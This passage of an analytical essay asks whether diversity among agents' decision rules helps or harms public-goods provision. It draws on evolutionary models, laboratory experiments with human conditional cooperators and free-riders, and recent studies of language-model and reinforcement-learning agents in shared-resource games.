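where σ measures how far the efforts complement each other. If σ = 0, G is the average effort, and one player can fully make up for another. As σ grows, G depends more and more on the weakest effort. Suppose one of two players puts in 1 and the other nothing. They produce 0.5 if σ = 0 and 0.25 if σ = 0.5, but nothing at all if σ is 1 or more.

Each player's material payoff is G^α − eᵢ^β/β, where α is between 0 and 1, so each additional unit of the good adds less to the payoff than the one before. If β = 1, every unit of effort lowers the payoff by the same amount, and if β is larger, each additional unit lowers it by more. Players maximise their own payoff plus λ times the payoffs of the others in the group. An egoist has λ = 0, a benevolent player has a positive λ, and a malevolent player has a negative λ and will accept a lower payoff to reduce the others'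 payoffs. The players' efforts form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their own effort given the efforts of the others. Values of λ that lead to higher material payoffs then spread by imitation, with small random changes.

Cheikbossian and Peña prove that a uniform population always moves towards

λ* = (α + σ − 1) / (n(β − α) + α + σ − 1)

This is positive if σ > 1 − α and negative if σ < 1 − α. When efforts are good substitutes, a malevolent player works less and gains from the extra work its partners do to compensate. When efforts are strong complements, a benevolent player's extra effort makes it worthwhile for its partners to work harder too.

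Whether the population stays at λ* depends on σ. It stays if efforts are complementary enough. If σ is below a lower threshold, the population reaches λ* and then splits, because players who care slightly more or slightly less than the rest now earn more. For pairs with α = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is about 0.186. The table gives three cases that Cheikbossian and Peña simulated with 5,000 players, and the provision their formulas imply for a uniform population at λ*. Egoists would provide a quarter of the best possible amount.

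| σ | λ* | Provision at λ*, relative to egoists | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 136% | Stays uniform |
| 0.3 | −0.25 | 56% | Stays uniform |
| 0.1 | −0.67 | 11% | Splits into types |

Splitting also requires that the cost of additional effort doesn't rise too steeply. In this example the threshold for σ falls as β increases and reaches zero at β = 1.25, so with a quadratic cost (β = 2) the population never splits. Larger groups make splitting less likely, because one player's preferences affect the others less. At σ = 0.16, populations split when players were matched in pairs but not when they were matched in fours. Splitting also requires that preferences evolve. If players copied effort levels directly, the same game would lead to a single, stable level.

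Cheikbossian and Peña do not derive how much the population provides after it has split, but their formulas can be used to test the effect of spread with the average held fixed. In an example with σ = 0.1, everyone in a uniform population has λ = −2/3, while half the players in a mixed population have −1/2 and the other half −5/6. When the two types in the mixed population are paired, the less malevolent player provides almost all of the public good, and the pair provides 1.9 times as much as a pair from the uniform population. Averaged over all random pairs, including those of a single type, the mixed population provides 1.6 times as much as the uniform one, but still less than a fifth of what egoists would provide.

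So the spread in preferences helps here, at least for this split, and provision is low because the average player is malevolent. Both effects arise because one player's effort easily replaces another's. A researcher who only compared the three populations in the table would find the least provision in the diverse one and might well blame its diversity.

### Why Salahshour's result can hold as well

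| What differs | Kind of diversity | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games or races | Position | Imposed |
| Share of the proceeds | Resources | Imposed |
| Number of investment levels | Repertoire | Imposed |
| Weight on others' payoffs | Decision rule | Evolves |

Whether agents can copy the traits that vary explains the disagreement better than the strength of the dilemma alone, since unequal networks help most at small r, where Salahshour finds that more varied beliefs reduce contributions. Salahshour varied traits that agents inherit, whereas agents cannot copy positions or resources. An agent that imitates a hub adopts its rule but not its connections, so evolution cannot turn these differences into ever finer ways of free-riding. Both effects could occur in the same population, which a researcher could test by placing Salahshour's binary and continuous agents on a scale-free network.

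Stewart and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Salahshour's, since they also varied what can evolve and found that more options helped when returns were low. The results probably differ because Stewart and colleagues' players respond to what others actually did. If a player invests a little less than its partner, the partner can see this in the next round and invest less in return. Salahshour's agents respond only to each other's beliefs, so small steps towards free-riding can go unpunished. If this is right, finer options should harm cooperation less in his model once agents play repeatedly and can see each other's contributions.

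## Human groups that mix conditional cooperators and free-riders

In laboratory games, people's contributions tend to fall from round to round, even though players can usually see what others contributed. A common explanation is that conditional cooperators meet free-riders and contribute less to avoid being exploited. To test this, experimenters have to identify each player's type before the group starts to play, because a conditional cooperator in a selfish group soon contributes as little as a free-rider.

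### How experimenters measure types

The standard method for measuring conditional cooperation comes from *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001). The experimenters put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so r was 1.6. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a 21-row table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die picked one member of each group, whose contribution came from the table, while the other three contributed the single amounts they had chosen. Since any row could cost real money and nobody played twice, a purely selfish student would do best by entering 0 in every row.

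Thirteen students (30%) were free-riders. Half were conditional cooperators, and another six gave more as the others' average contribution rose to about 10, then less as it rose further. The conditional cooperators were less generous than the name suggests. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the entries in the whole group's tables were higher than the others' average.

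Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found 55% conditional cooperators, 23% free-riders, 12% with the hump-shaped pattern and 10% who fitted none of these. Half of the students filled in the table before ten rounds of ordinary play and half after, and the two groups' tables were similar. Types may be less stable over longer periods. *Experience in public goods experiments* reports more selfish people and fewer unconditional cooperators among students who had taken part in more experiments.

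People also vary more than the types suggest. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) describes a pooled sample of 551 participants from six earlier studies. They filled in 397 different contribution tables, 381 of which were unique to one person, so sorting them into a handful of types takes some judgment. In the pooled sample, 38.8% matched others' contributions roughly one for one, compared with a quarter of participants in the paper's own experiment.

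Some economists suspect that people who match others' contributions are just confused about the game. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this by adding three games in which contributing something is in a player's own interest. In one of them, a player earns most by giving 7 tokens, whatever the others do, so matching others who give 3 would leave everyone worse off than giving 7. Most people who matched one for one in the standard game avoided this mistake. They matched others when that raised the group's earnings and otherwise gave the amount that was best for themselves, which confused people would be unlikely to do.

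### What one free-rider can do

Suppose four conditional cooperators and one free-rider play ten rounds together. Each cooperator gives 20 tokens in round 1 and then matches the average that the other four members gave in the previous round. The free-rider always gives 0. In round 2, each cooperator has seen three contributions of 20 and one of 0, so it gives 15, and in round 3 it gives 11.25. The cooperators' contributions fall by a quarter each round, to about 1.5 tokens each by round 10.

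If 20 such cooperators and five free-riders are split into five groups with one free-rider in each, the average contribution in round 10 is 1.2 tokens. If the free-riders instead have a group to themselves, the cooperators keep giving 20 tokens each in every round, and the overall average is 16. The population is equally diverse in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from mixing the two types within groups.

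Free-riders weren't essential to the decline in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, although the example makes them look so. Either before or after filling in their tables, the 140 students played ten rounds in groups of four that the computer reshuffled every round. They also guessed what the others would give. Average contributions started at 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds to test whether growing pessimism explained the fall in contributions. Students moved their expectations about 40% of the way towards what they had just seen, so someone who expected 8 and saw 4 would next expect a little over 6. When simulated players updated their expectations this way and gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8, so pessimism alone doesn't explain the decline. When the players instead gave what the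 students' tables implied, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory.

In another simulation, all players were identical. Each followed the average of the students' tables:

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average

With identical players, contributions fell almost as they had with the real mix of types. The two differed only towards the end, when the identical players' contributions levelled off and the real students' kept falling. Fischbacher and Gächter call the differences between people "surprisingly unimportant" for the decline. They attribute it to most people only partly matching what others give, and say free-riders merely speed it up.

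The formula gives a rough estimate of how much the free-riders matter. If players expect others to repeat the contributions they last saw, contributions settle at about 1.7 tokens. The free-riders' tables contain only zeros, so the average table of the other 77% of students must have a slope of about 0.55, compared with 0.425 for all students. Without any free-riders, contributions would still collapse from 8 tokens to about 2.8.

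Replacing everyone with the average person changes so little because the average response depends only on the average line, provided that people's tables are roughly straight lines and everyone faces the same average contribution. The average response is the same whether everyone gives 80% of what others give, or four in five people match others exactly and the fifth gives nothing. Reshuffling the groups each round brings an experiment close to having everyone face the same average contribution.

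| 25 people in groups of five | Average in round 1 | Average in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One free-rider in each group | 16 | 1.2 |
| Free-riders in a group of their own | 16 | 16 |
| Everyone starts at 16 and gives 80% of the others' average | 16 | 2.1 |

A uniform population with the same average disposition thus does nearly as badly as the mixed one, and regrouping can't improve its results because its members are all alike. The mixed population can do much better than the uniform one, provided its exact matchers play with each other.

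### What happened when experimenters sorted people

In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) grouped students in St. Gallen by how much they contributed to a public good. The students first played a single round in random groups of three. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.6 to every member of the group. The students didn't know that their choices would affect what came next. Gächter and Thöni then ranked them by contribution and put the top three together, then the next three, and so on. They told the students about the ranking and what their new partners had contributed, and the groups played ten rounds. In the control sessions, the groups were random.

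Students in sorted groups gave 13.9 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 in random groups. Each token contributed added 0.8 tokens to the group's total earnings, so sorting raised earnings by about 3.5 tokens per person per round.

| Third of the groups | First single round | Ten rounds, sorted | Ten rounds, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |

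(The two bottom figures follow approximately from the other averages. The first column refers to the students who were later in sorted groups.)

The top groups behaved much as the worked example predicts, but the bottom groups did not. Even in the last round, at least half of the top groups' members gave all 20 tokens. Members of the bottom groups had given almost nothing in the first single round, and Gächter and Thöni expected them to go on free-riding, but these students contributed substantially until cooperation collapsed at the end. Gächter and Thöni suggest that they realised they had no cooperators to exploit and could earn more only by cooperating among themselves. Some may also have thought that their partners were conditional cooperators who had expected little from others. Either such pessimism or free-riding could explain a single low contribution.

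The comparisons between thirds are biased because Gächter and Thöni ranked the random groups after the fact, by their contributions over the ten rounds. The top third of random groups therefore includes some that happened to go well, and the bottom third some that happened to go badly. As a result, the sorted groups look worse than they should at the top and better than they should at the bottom. The overall averages don't have this problem, and they are the best evidence here that mixing lowers contributions.

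The gain is larger than I would have expected from Fischbacher and Gächter's tables, which imply that even a population without free-riders loses most of its contributions. But the return per token was higher in St. Gallen, and the groups stayed together, so a student who contributed could hope to influence what the same partners did later.

Knowing about the sorting may also have helped. In *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments* (2004), Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and colleagues compared random regrouping with grouping people by their contributions, and cooperators gave significantly more under the second. The participants did not know how they were being grouped, according to a later draft by de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, *One Bad Apple* (2009), so sorting seems to work even when people are unaware of it. However, a gain for cooperators does not show that sorting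 raises contributions overall, because free-riders might give less once they have only each other. Ockenfels and Weimann (1999) sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds of a repeated game and found no effect, according to Gächter and Thöni, who suspect that behaviour in a repeated game is a poor guide to disposition because selfish people may contribute for strategic reasons.

### One bad apple

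De Oliveira and colleagues avoided this difficulty by measuring types on a different day, using a version of the contribution table. They invited only people who were clearly selfish or clearly conditional cooperators (102 in the draft) and formed groups of three with every possible combination of the two types. The groups played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.5 per token. Half of the participants learned which types were in their group.

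The published version, *One bad apple?* (2014), reports that groups with more selfish members earned less for two reasons. Selfish people contributed less themselves, a composition effect. They also caused the conditional cooperators to contribute less, and this effect grew with the number of selfish members. Because of this second effect, mixing the two types lowers total contributions unless selfish people give enough extra in cooperative company to make up for it. The draft suggests the opposite, since selfish people with the same expectations about others' contributions gave less when their group contained more conditional cooperators.

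A three-person group with one selfish member and another with two together contain three selfish people and three conditional cooperators, the same as one group of each pure type. In the draft, participants who did not know their group's composition gave about 7.1 tokens on average in the mixed groups and 7.0 in the pure ones. These figures are from the first round, before anyone could react to the others, so one would expect no difference. If mixing lowers contributions, the effect has to develop as people see what their partners do.

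The draft and the published paper reach different conclusions about whether it matters that people know each other's types. In the draft, conditional cooperators who knew they were grouped with other conditional cooperators gave 16 tokens in the first round, compared with 9.5 for those who didn't know. The draft's explanation is that cooperators need to be sure there are no free-riders in the group. But there were only nine informed cooperators, and they had already given 13.8 tokens in a trial round before they were told anything, compared with 9.5 for the others, so about two-thirds of the gap was there from the start. In the published paper, information about types makes no difference to the results, which seems more plausible to me.

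Contributions declined even in groups made up only of conditional cooperators. Partial matching is enough to explain this decline. The draft instead attributes it to people reacting more strongly when others give less than expected than when they give more, but the estimates hardly support that. For each token of difference, people lowered their next contribution by 0.067 when others gave less than expected and raised it by 0.054 when others gave more, and the uncertainty in both figures is larger than the gap between them.

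A free-rider does some harm to a group, but less than the proverb about bad apples suggests. The draft describes the damage as gradual, and the other members were less cooperative than in the worked example.

### Reactions to uneven contributions

A conditional cooperator in a mixed group sees contributions that are both low and uneven. Van den Berg and colleagues separated these two features by giving participants hypothetical scenarios that compared sets of contributions with the same average but different degrees of unevenness.

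| The three others give | Average response | Share who give 0 | Share who give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10 | 4.3 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 0, 0, 20 | 3.7 | 53% | 2% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 7.7 | 15% | 2% |
| 0, 10, 20 | 6.9 | 30% | 7% |
| 10, 10, 20 | 9.4 | 14% | 13% |
| 0, 20, 20 | 8.3 | 32% | 21% |

The last pair comes closest to testing the effect of one free-rider among cooperators. When one of the other members gave nothing and two gave everything, more than twice as many people gave nothing as when the others gave 10, 10 and 20. The share who gave everything also rose, so the average contribution fell by only about a tenth. Uneven contributions lowered the average response by a similar proportion in the other two pairs.

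This cost of uneven contributions is real but modest compared with the effect of partial matching. Even when the three others all gave 10, people responded with 7.7. The more polarised responses could matter more in the long run, because they make the next round's contributions uneven too. But the people who gave more in uneven groups had contributed 72% more in the earlier ten rounds of real play than those who gave less. If such people tend to end up together, they may tolerate an occasional lapse that would lead others to stop contributing.

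### When members differ in what they gain or produce

People can also differ in how much they benefit from the public good (their valuation) or in how much their contributions add to it (their capability). Koelle (2017), in *Heterogeneity and cooperation*, compared groups with each kind of difference to groups of equals. Groups of three stayed together for 20 rounds, each member received 20 tokens per round, and members could punish each other in the last ten rounds. Unequal valuations reduced cooperation, whereas unequal capabilities raised contributions and made them more stable.

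A made-up example shows how unequal valuation differs from unequal capability. Three members each contribute one token. In an equal group, each token might return 0.5 to every member, so each gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If one member values the good more and gets 0.7 from every token while the other two get 0.4, the first gains 1.1 and the others 0.2 each. If one member is instead more capable, so that this member's token returns 0.7 to everybody and each of the other two tokens returns 0.4, every member gains 0.5, as in the equal group.

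The total gain is 1.5 in all three cases. With unequal valuations, equal contributions mostly benefit one person, so members who want to be fair may disagree about how much each should give. With unequal capabilities, equal contributions also give everyone the same gain, and the most capable member does the most good and loses the least by contributing. Koelle likewise attributes the results to differences in how much contributions benefit other members, and concludes that the kind of asymmetry matters rather than asymmetry itself.

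Other experiments with unequal returns also have mixed results. *Heterogeneous Productivity in Voluntary Public Good Provision* (2011) reports that contributions generally rose when members knew about the differences. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) found that unequal returns lowered the amounts people gave without knowing others' contributions, but barely changed how people responded to those contributions. A third of their conditional cooperators and all the selfish participants didn't react to the inequality.

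Unequal valuations are also a reason to be careful with field studies of ethnic diversity and public goods, which Salahshour compares with his model. If two communities want schools that teach in different languages, they may contribute little to a shared school even if everyone in both is a conditional cooperator. Ethnic groups can also differ in income or live in separate neighbourhoods, so a measure of ethnic diversity may reflect differences in resources or in how much the groups mix. Researchers could therefore infer little about decision rules from even a strong association between ethnic diversity and low contributions, unless they had also measured people's types, for example with contribution tables.

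## Different AI models sharing one environment

Contribution tables also work on AI agents, whose answers vary much less than people's. Among the students in Zurich, 30% were free-riders, but *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) found none among 540 AI agents in a similar test.

### Copies of a model behave alike

Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro took units from a shared store for eight periods, in groups of four copies of the same model. Each agent then stated how much it would take at each of ten possible averages of what the others took. In the version where the units had no lasting effect on the agent, 92% of the Claude agents, 100% of the Llama agents and 95% of the Nova agents planned to take less the more the others took.

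Downes and colleagues treat these "conditional withdrawers" as the counterpart of conditional cooperators, but the two rules are closer to opposites. A conditional cooperator takes more when others do, while a conditional withdrawer takes less to make up for their excess. The withdrawer therefore doesn't start a downward spiral, but it is easy to exploit.

We can conclude little from the absence of free-riders, because the program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty. No agent could affect another, so none could free-ride. The uniformity is more informative, although it depended on the situation. When agents had to keep a reserve above zero to stay in the game, only 51% of the Nova agents were still conditional withdrawers, and 27% took more when others took more. The label also hides differences in how much agents planned to take. If the others took little, Llama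 agents planned to take 30 units or more when they had no reserve to maintain, and about 18 when they did.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared twelve small open models with published results for people. In one public goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with a return of 0.4 per point, the same return as in Zurich. Eleven models completed enough runs to count, and the table shows five of them.

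| | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People (benchmark) | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |

Three of these models started at the same level as people and then diverged, so most of the difference between them would not have shown up in a single round. In the last round, the standard deviation was at most 10 percentage points between groups of the same model and about 30 between the eleven models' averages.

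*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) examined differences between individuals, which group averages can hide. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with a similar temptation, each of 625 agents played against its four neighbours on a lattice. The share of rounds in which an individual cooperated had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among copies of Llama 4. Giving each copy a random temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) or a short description such as "student" hardly changed the copies' standard deviation. On a network where agents had between two and 16 neighbours, it rose to 15 points, against 16 for people. Unequal positions in a network can evidently make identical models behave differently.

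Instructions about an agent's aims affect its behaviour much more than a label such as "student". In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, two models that had always cooperated stopped cooperating entirely when their instructions described them as self-interested. Two assistants running on the same model can therefore act like opposite types if their users want different things, and a thousand copies with the same instructions may be close to a single type. Prompt details unrelated to an agent's aims can also change its behaviour. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

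How much models differ also depends on the game. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that most of the 41 models came close to the best joint outcome in coordination games, where the players' interests largely agree. The same models' results varied widely in games about a shared resource.

### Five models at a river and in an orchard

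All these groups consisted of copies of one model. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also put five different models into one group, and used much more capable models.

The agents move around a small grid world and score points by eating apples. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents see only part of the map and only their own scores, cannot talk to each other, and carry short notes from one trial to the next. Every model gets the same instructions, including that only the agent's own apples count. The diversity in the mixed group therefore comes from the models and a few of their settings, not from differences in what users asked for.

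In the cleaning task, apples grow only while a river is clean enough. Dark waste has to become medium, then light, before it turns into water, and each change needs its own tool. An agent makes a tool by picking up two basic ones in the right order, and it has to learn by trial and error which orders work. There are about 58 million possible sets of rules. An agent at the river is away from the apples, which go to whoever gets there first.

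In the orchard task, the trees start full. An eaten apple grows back only while other apples hang nearby, and faster when there are more of them. A patch the agents have eaten bare stays bare for the rest of the trial. The reward for an apple depends on its colour and ripeness, and the agents also have to learn how. They can fire a beam that puts another agent out of action for 12 steps.

Guo and colleagues first tested eight models in teams of five copies of the same model, with three episodes per task. The table covers the five models that later played together. The river figures are averages over the second to fifth trials.

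| Team of five copies | River cells improved in first 50 steps | Step at which the team ate its first apple | Orchard points per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 47 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18 | 74 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15 | 179 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 | 188 | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | 153 | 8.6 |

River cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents in nearly every team. Guo and colleagues measure this with an effective number of cleaners, which is 1 divided by the sum of each agent's squared share of the work. This number is 5 when five agents share the work equally, and 2.5 when one agent does 60% and the other four do 10% each.

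Copies of the same model could take very different roles. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without entering the river, while another copy on its team cleared 49 cells and ate none. They had the same decision rule but had seen different things. An agent that finds plenty of apples while others clean may conclude that it can leave that work to them.

When a few agents do most of the cleaning, this can be a sensible division of labour as well as a sign of free-riding, and the team's total cleaning helps distinguish the two. Claude and Gemma teams kept their total cleaning high. Teams of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free-riding.

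No team kept the orchard alive for a whole trial, but Claude's lasted much longer than the others. Claude's higher score probably came less from this than from the value of the apples it picked. Dividing the points per agent by the average points per apple gives about 16 apples for each Claude agent and about 14 for each agent of the other four models. Claude's apples were worth 0.84 points on average and the others' about 0.67, because Claude more often picked them at the most valuable stage. Picking at that stage can also require restraint from other agents, since they may eat an apple before it gets there.

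From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back wouldn't benefit them because others would strip the patches anyway. They did not know that the others were copies of the same model. Even a team of identical agents can stop cooperating if its members expect each other to strip the patches.

Guo and colleagues then formed a mixed team with one agent from each of the five models, again for three episodes per task. At the river, the Claude agent kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew over the trials, while Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. However, the Claude agent earned far less than Claude agents did in their own team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

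In the orchard, the mixed team stripped the trees as fast as the single-model teams of the four less restrained models. The Claude agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and one of its notes reads "Apples held back mostly go to others". Its score fell to the level of the other models, and some of those models scored slightly better than they did among their own copies. In one episode, the Claude agent also tried its beam on the worst offender, without success.

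### Why one cooperator was enough at the river

The incentives differ between the two tasks. Guo and colleagues measured them with teams of GPT-6 Luna agents, telling some to care about the whole group and others only about their own score. In the orchard, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones however many of the others cooperated. At the river, an agent also did better by exploiting four cooperators than by joining them. But if the other four were all selfish, it did better by cooperating. Apples grow only if somebody cleans, so even a selfish agent has a reason to clean if it expects nobody else to.

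Cleaning and restraint also combine across agents in different ways, which economists describe with an aggregation rule. Each agent's cleaning adds to the total. Waste slowly returns, but the other agents cannot undo a cleaner's work, so one hard-working agent can partly replace four idle ones. Restraint works only if nearly every agent near a patch shows it, because the others can eat whatever one agent leaves. Suppose five agents visit a patch with ten apples. If all five leave their shares of two, ten apples remain to support regrowth. If only one does and the others eat everything they find, the patch ends up bare.

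This may explain why the same model behaved so differently. At the river, the Claude agent made up for what others failed to do, much like the conditional withdrawers in Downes and colleagues' experiment. In the orchard, it acted like a conditional cooperator and gave up when others didn't hold back. A model's behavioural type is therefore hard to infer from one game. Its full decision rule includes how it responds to different kinds of problem, so two models that behave alike at the river may differ in the orchard.

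### Which comparison measures an effect of diversity

The mixed team did worse than the all-Claude team in both tasks. Someone choosing the model for all five agents would need that comparison, but the difference also reflects replacing four Claude agents with less cooperative ones.

The effect of mixing is the difference between the mixed team's result and the average result of the five teams of copies, which together contain the same models in the same proportions.

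In the orchard, the five teams of copies averaged 10.1 points per agent. The mixed team very probably earned less. If the Claude agent's score fell from 13.5 to about 10, for example, the other four would have had to gain almost 0.9 points each to make up for it, and only some of them gained even slightly. So mixing seems to have done some harm here, though much less than a comparison with the best team suggests.

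A mixed team that comes second at the river may have collected more or fewer apples than the average team of copies. Suppose the teams of copies collect 50, 20, 18, 15 and 12 apples, an average of 23. A mixed team would come second with either 21 apples, which is below the average, or 30, which is well above it.

Spreading committed cleaners across teams is likely to help at the river, because the first cleaner in a team probably achieves more than the fifth. Suppose a team with no committed cleaner collects 20 apples, a team with one collects 45 and a team with five collects 60. Five teams then collect 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 apples if all five cleaners are in one team, and 5 × 45 = 225 if each team has one. In the orchard, by contrast, one restrained agent achieves almost nothing by itself, so spreading restrained agents thinly wastes their restraint.

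Mixing the same five models can thus raise or lower the total. In the earlier example of conditional cooperators and free-riders, mixing was harmful because a few free-riders caused everyone else to stop contributing. Agents that keep contributing when others don't can make mixing beneficial, at least for the group as a whole.

The models also differ in skill. DeepSeek teams spent about 3.4 steps making tools for each cell they improved, compared with 1.6 for Claude, so it may be efficient for a DeepSeek agent to leave the cleaning to Claude. But skill doesn't explain everything, because GPT-6 Sol teams needed only 1.4 steps and still cleaned less as the trials went on. One mixed team and three episodes per task are too little data to separate the effect of skill from that of willingness to contribute.

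*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares each of six mixed teams of three agents with the average for teams made up of copies of the same models. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most scored higher on the basic tasks. In five of the six, the total score was within 0.8 points of the average for the teams of copies. The agents in this benchmark have no conflict of interest, so free-riding does not explain the loss in coordination. Agents that run on different models may find it harder to predict each other's plans.

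### Adding permanent contributors

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add "anchoring agents" to a public goods game. These are simple programs that always contribute everything, whatever the others do. Ten agents play for ten rounds with r = 3, so each contributed token returns 0.3 to its contributor. They start with 10 tokens each, carry their earnings over, and choose what share of their wealth to contribute in each round. Zero, one or two of the ten are anchoring agents, and the others in a group all run on the same model, which is GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

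The table gives estimated trends for the agents that run on a language model, excluding the anchoring agents' own contributions. DeepSeek-V3 is the reference model. The last column applies the trends to a group that starts at 55%, roughly where groups without anchoring agents began.

| Anchoring agents | Change in contributions per round | Level in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 percentage points | 27% |
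| 1 | −0.2 | 53% |
| 2 | +1.2 | 66% |

One anchoring agent in ten was enough to stop nearly all of the decline. Showing the agents what each of the others had contributed, instead of only the average, improved the trend by 3.1 points per round. This was about as much as one anchoring agent did, and it didn't require changing the group's members.

Groups with anchoring agents are more diverse but also more cooperative on average, so the experiment tests a change in composition. Testing the effect of diversity alone would require adding a permanent free-rider for every permanent contributor. The anchoring agents also changed how much the other members gave, as in de Oliveira and colleagues' experiment.

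Hu and colleagues are less impressed with how the other agents responded. With two anchoring agents in the group, the others underestimated the group's contributions by 5 points more than before, and the amount they gave fell by a further 4 points relative to their own estimates, which Hu and colleagues interpret as strategic free-riding. But much of this could be because the anchoring agents raise the average. If seven other agents give 50% and two anchoring agents give 100%, the average is 61%, so an agent that gives 50% with or without anchoring agents is now 11 points below the average. The total shortfall of 9 points is therefore not evidence that the anchoring agents made the others less generous.

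The improvement didn't last in a new setting. In an eleventh round, each agent played once with "9 new strangers" and no anchoring agents, and kept only a summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with anchoring agents gave no more than those from groups without them. The main exception was GPT-4.1, which gave about 2 more of its 10 tokens if it came from a group with two anchoring agents where individual contributions were visible.

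Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a cooperative norm. The data also fit ordinary conditional cooperation, since a person who gives generously among generous partners may give less to strangers with no track record. Both explanations suggest that whoever runs such a system has to keep the permanent contributors in place.

### Learners with varied preferences

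Researchers had studied variety among artificial agents in earlier versions of the river and orchard tasks. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learners, which are neural networks that start with no knowledge of the game and learn from rewards by trial and error. The experimenters gave these agents their dispositions directly, whereas a language model's dispositions come from its earlier training.

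Each learner had a target for how rewards should be divided, written as an angle:

angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

A target angle of 0° means all the reward goes to the agent itself, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means all the reward goes to the others. An agent that earns 20 while the others average 10 is at about 27°. The program subtracted more from an agent's reward the further its actual angle was from its target.

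McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in random groups of five. All agents in a uniform population had the same target, while the targets in varied populations had a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The table shows the total rewards at the end of training.

| Average target | Orchard, uniform | Orchard, varied | River, uniform | River, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
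| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Only the 45° row has uniform and varied populations with the same average. In the orchard, the varied populations earned 15% more, but their results differed so much that this could easily be chance. At the river, both kinds of population earned almost nothing. Raising the average from 45° to 75° had a far larger effect than adding variety at 45°. The high figure of 1,939 for varied populations at the river may also be partly due to their average of 75°, and McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population with that target to compare them with.

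They also tested whether a wider spread of targets helped among the varied populations. In the orchard, a wider spread was associated with a somewhat higher median reward if the average agent was already generous. At the river, they found no significant effect of this kind. These results are weak evidence that spread helps, and they show no harm from it.

Variety had a clearer effect on what the agents learned to do. In the uniform populations of altruists, every agent wanted the others to have the rewards, but some agents still had to collect the apples. These populations specialised, so that most agents served the group and a few collected the rewards, and the agents kept these roles whoever they were playing with. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, these populations scored only 0.41 at the river, while varied populations with an average of 75° scored 0.87. McKee and colleagues argue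 that varied populations produce more flexible agents, which can both work and harvest.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied what another agent could learn from a population with mixed social value orientations. They trained four agents in three two-player games, with target orientations from −15° (willing to harm others) to 75°. These agents learned to cooperate to different degrees, whereas four selfish agents ended up behaving much alike. They then trained a new, selfish agent against each group of four.

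| Payoff to a player who | Stag hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defects against a defector | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In the stag hunt, the learner that trained with varied partners tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken, it tended to defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which gives the higher payoff in that game. Learners that had trained only with selfish partners did not adapt to their partners in this way. The river task resembles chicken, since cleaning is worthwhile if nobody else will do it, and the orchard task resembles the prisoner's dilemma.

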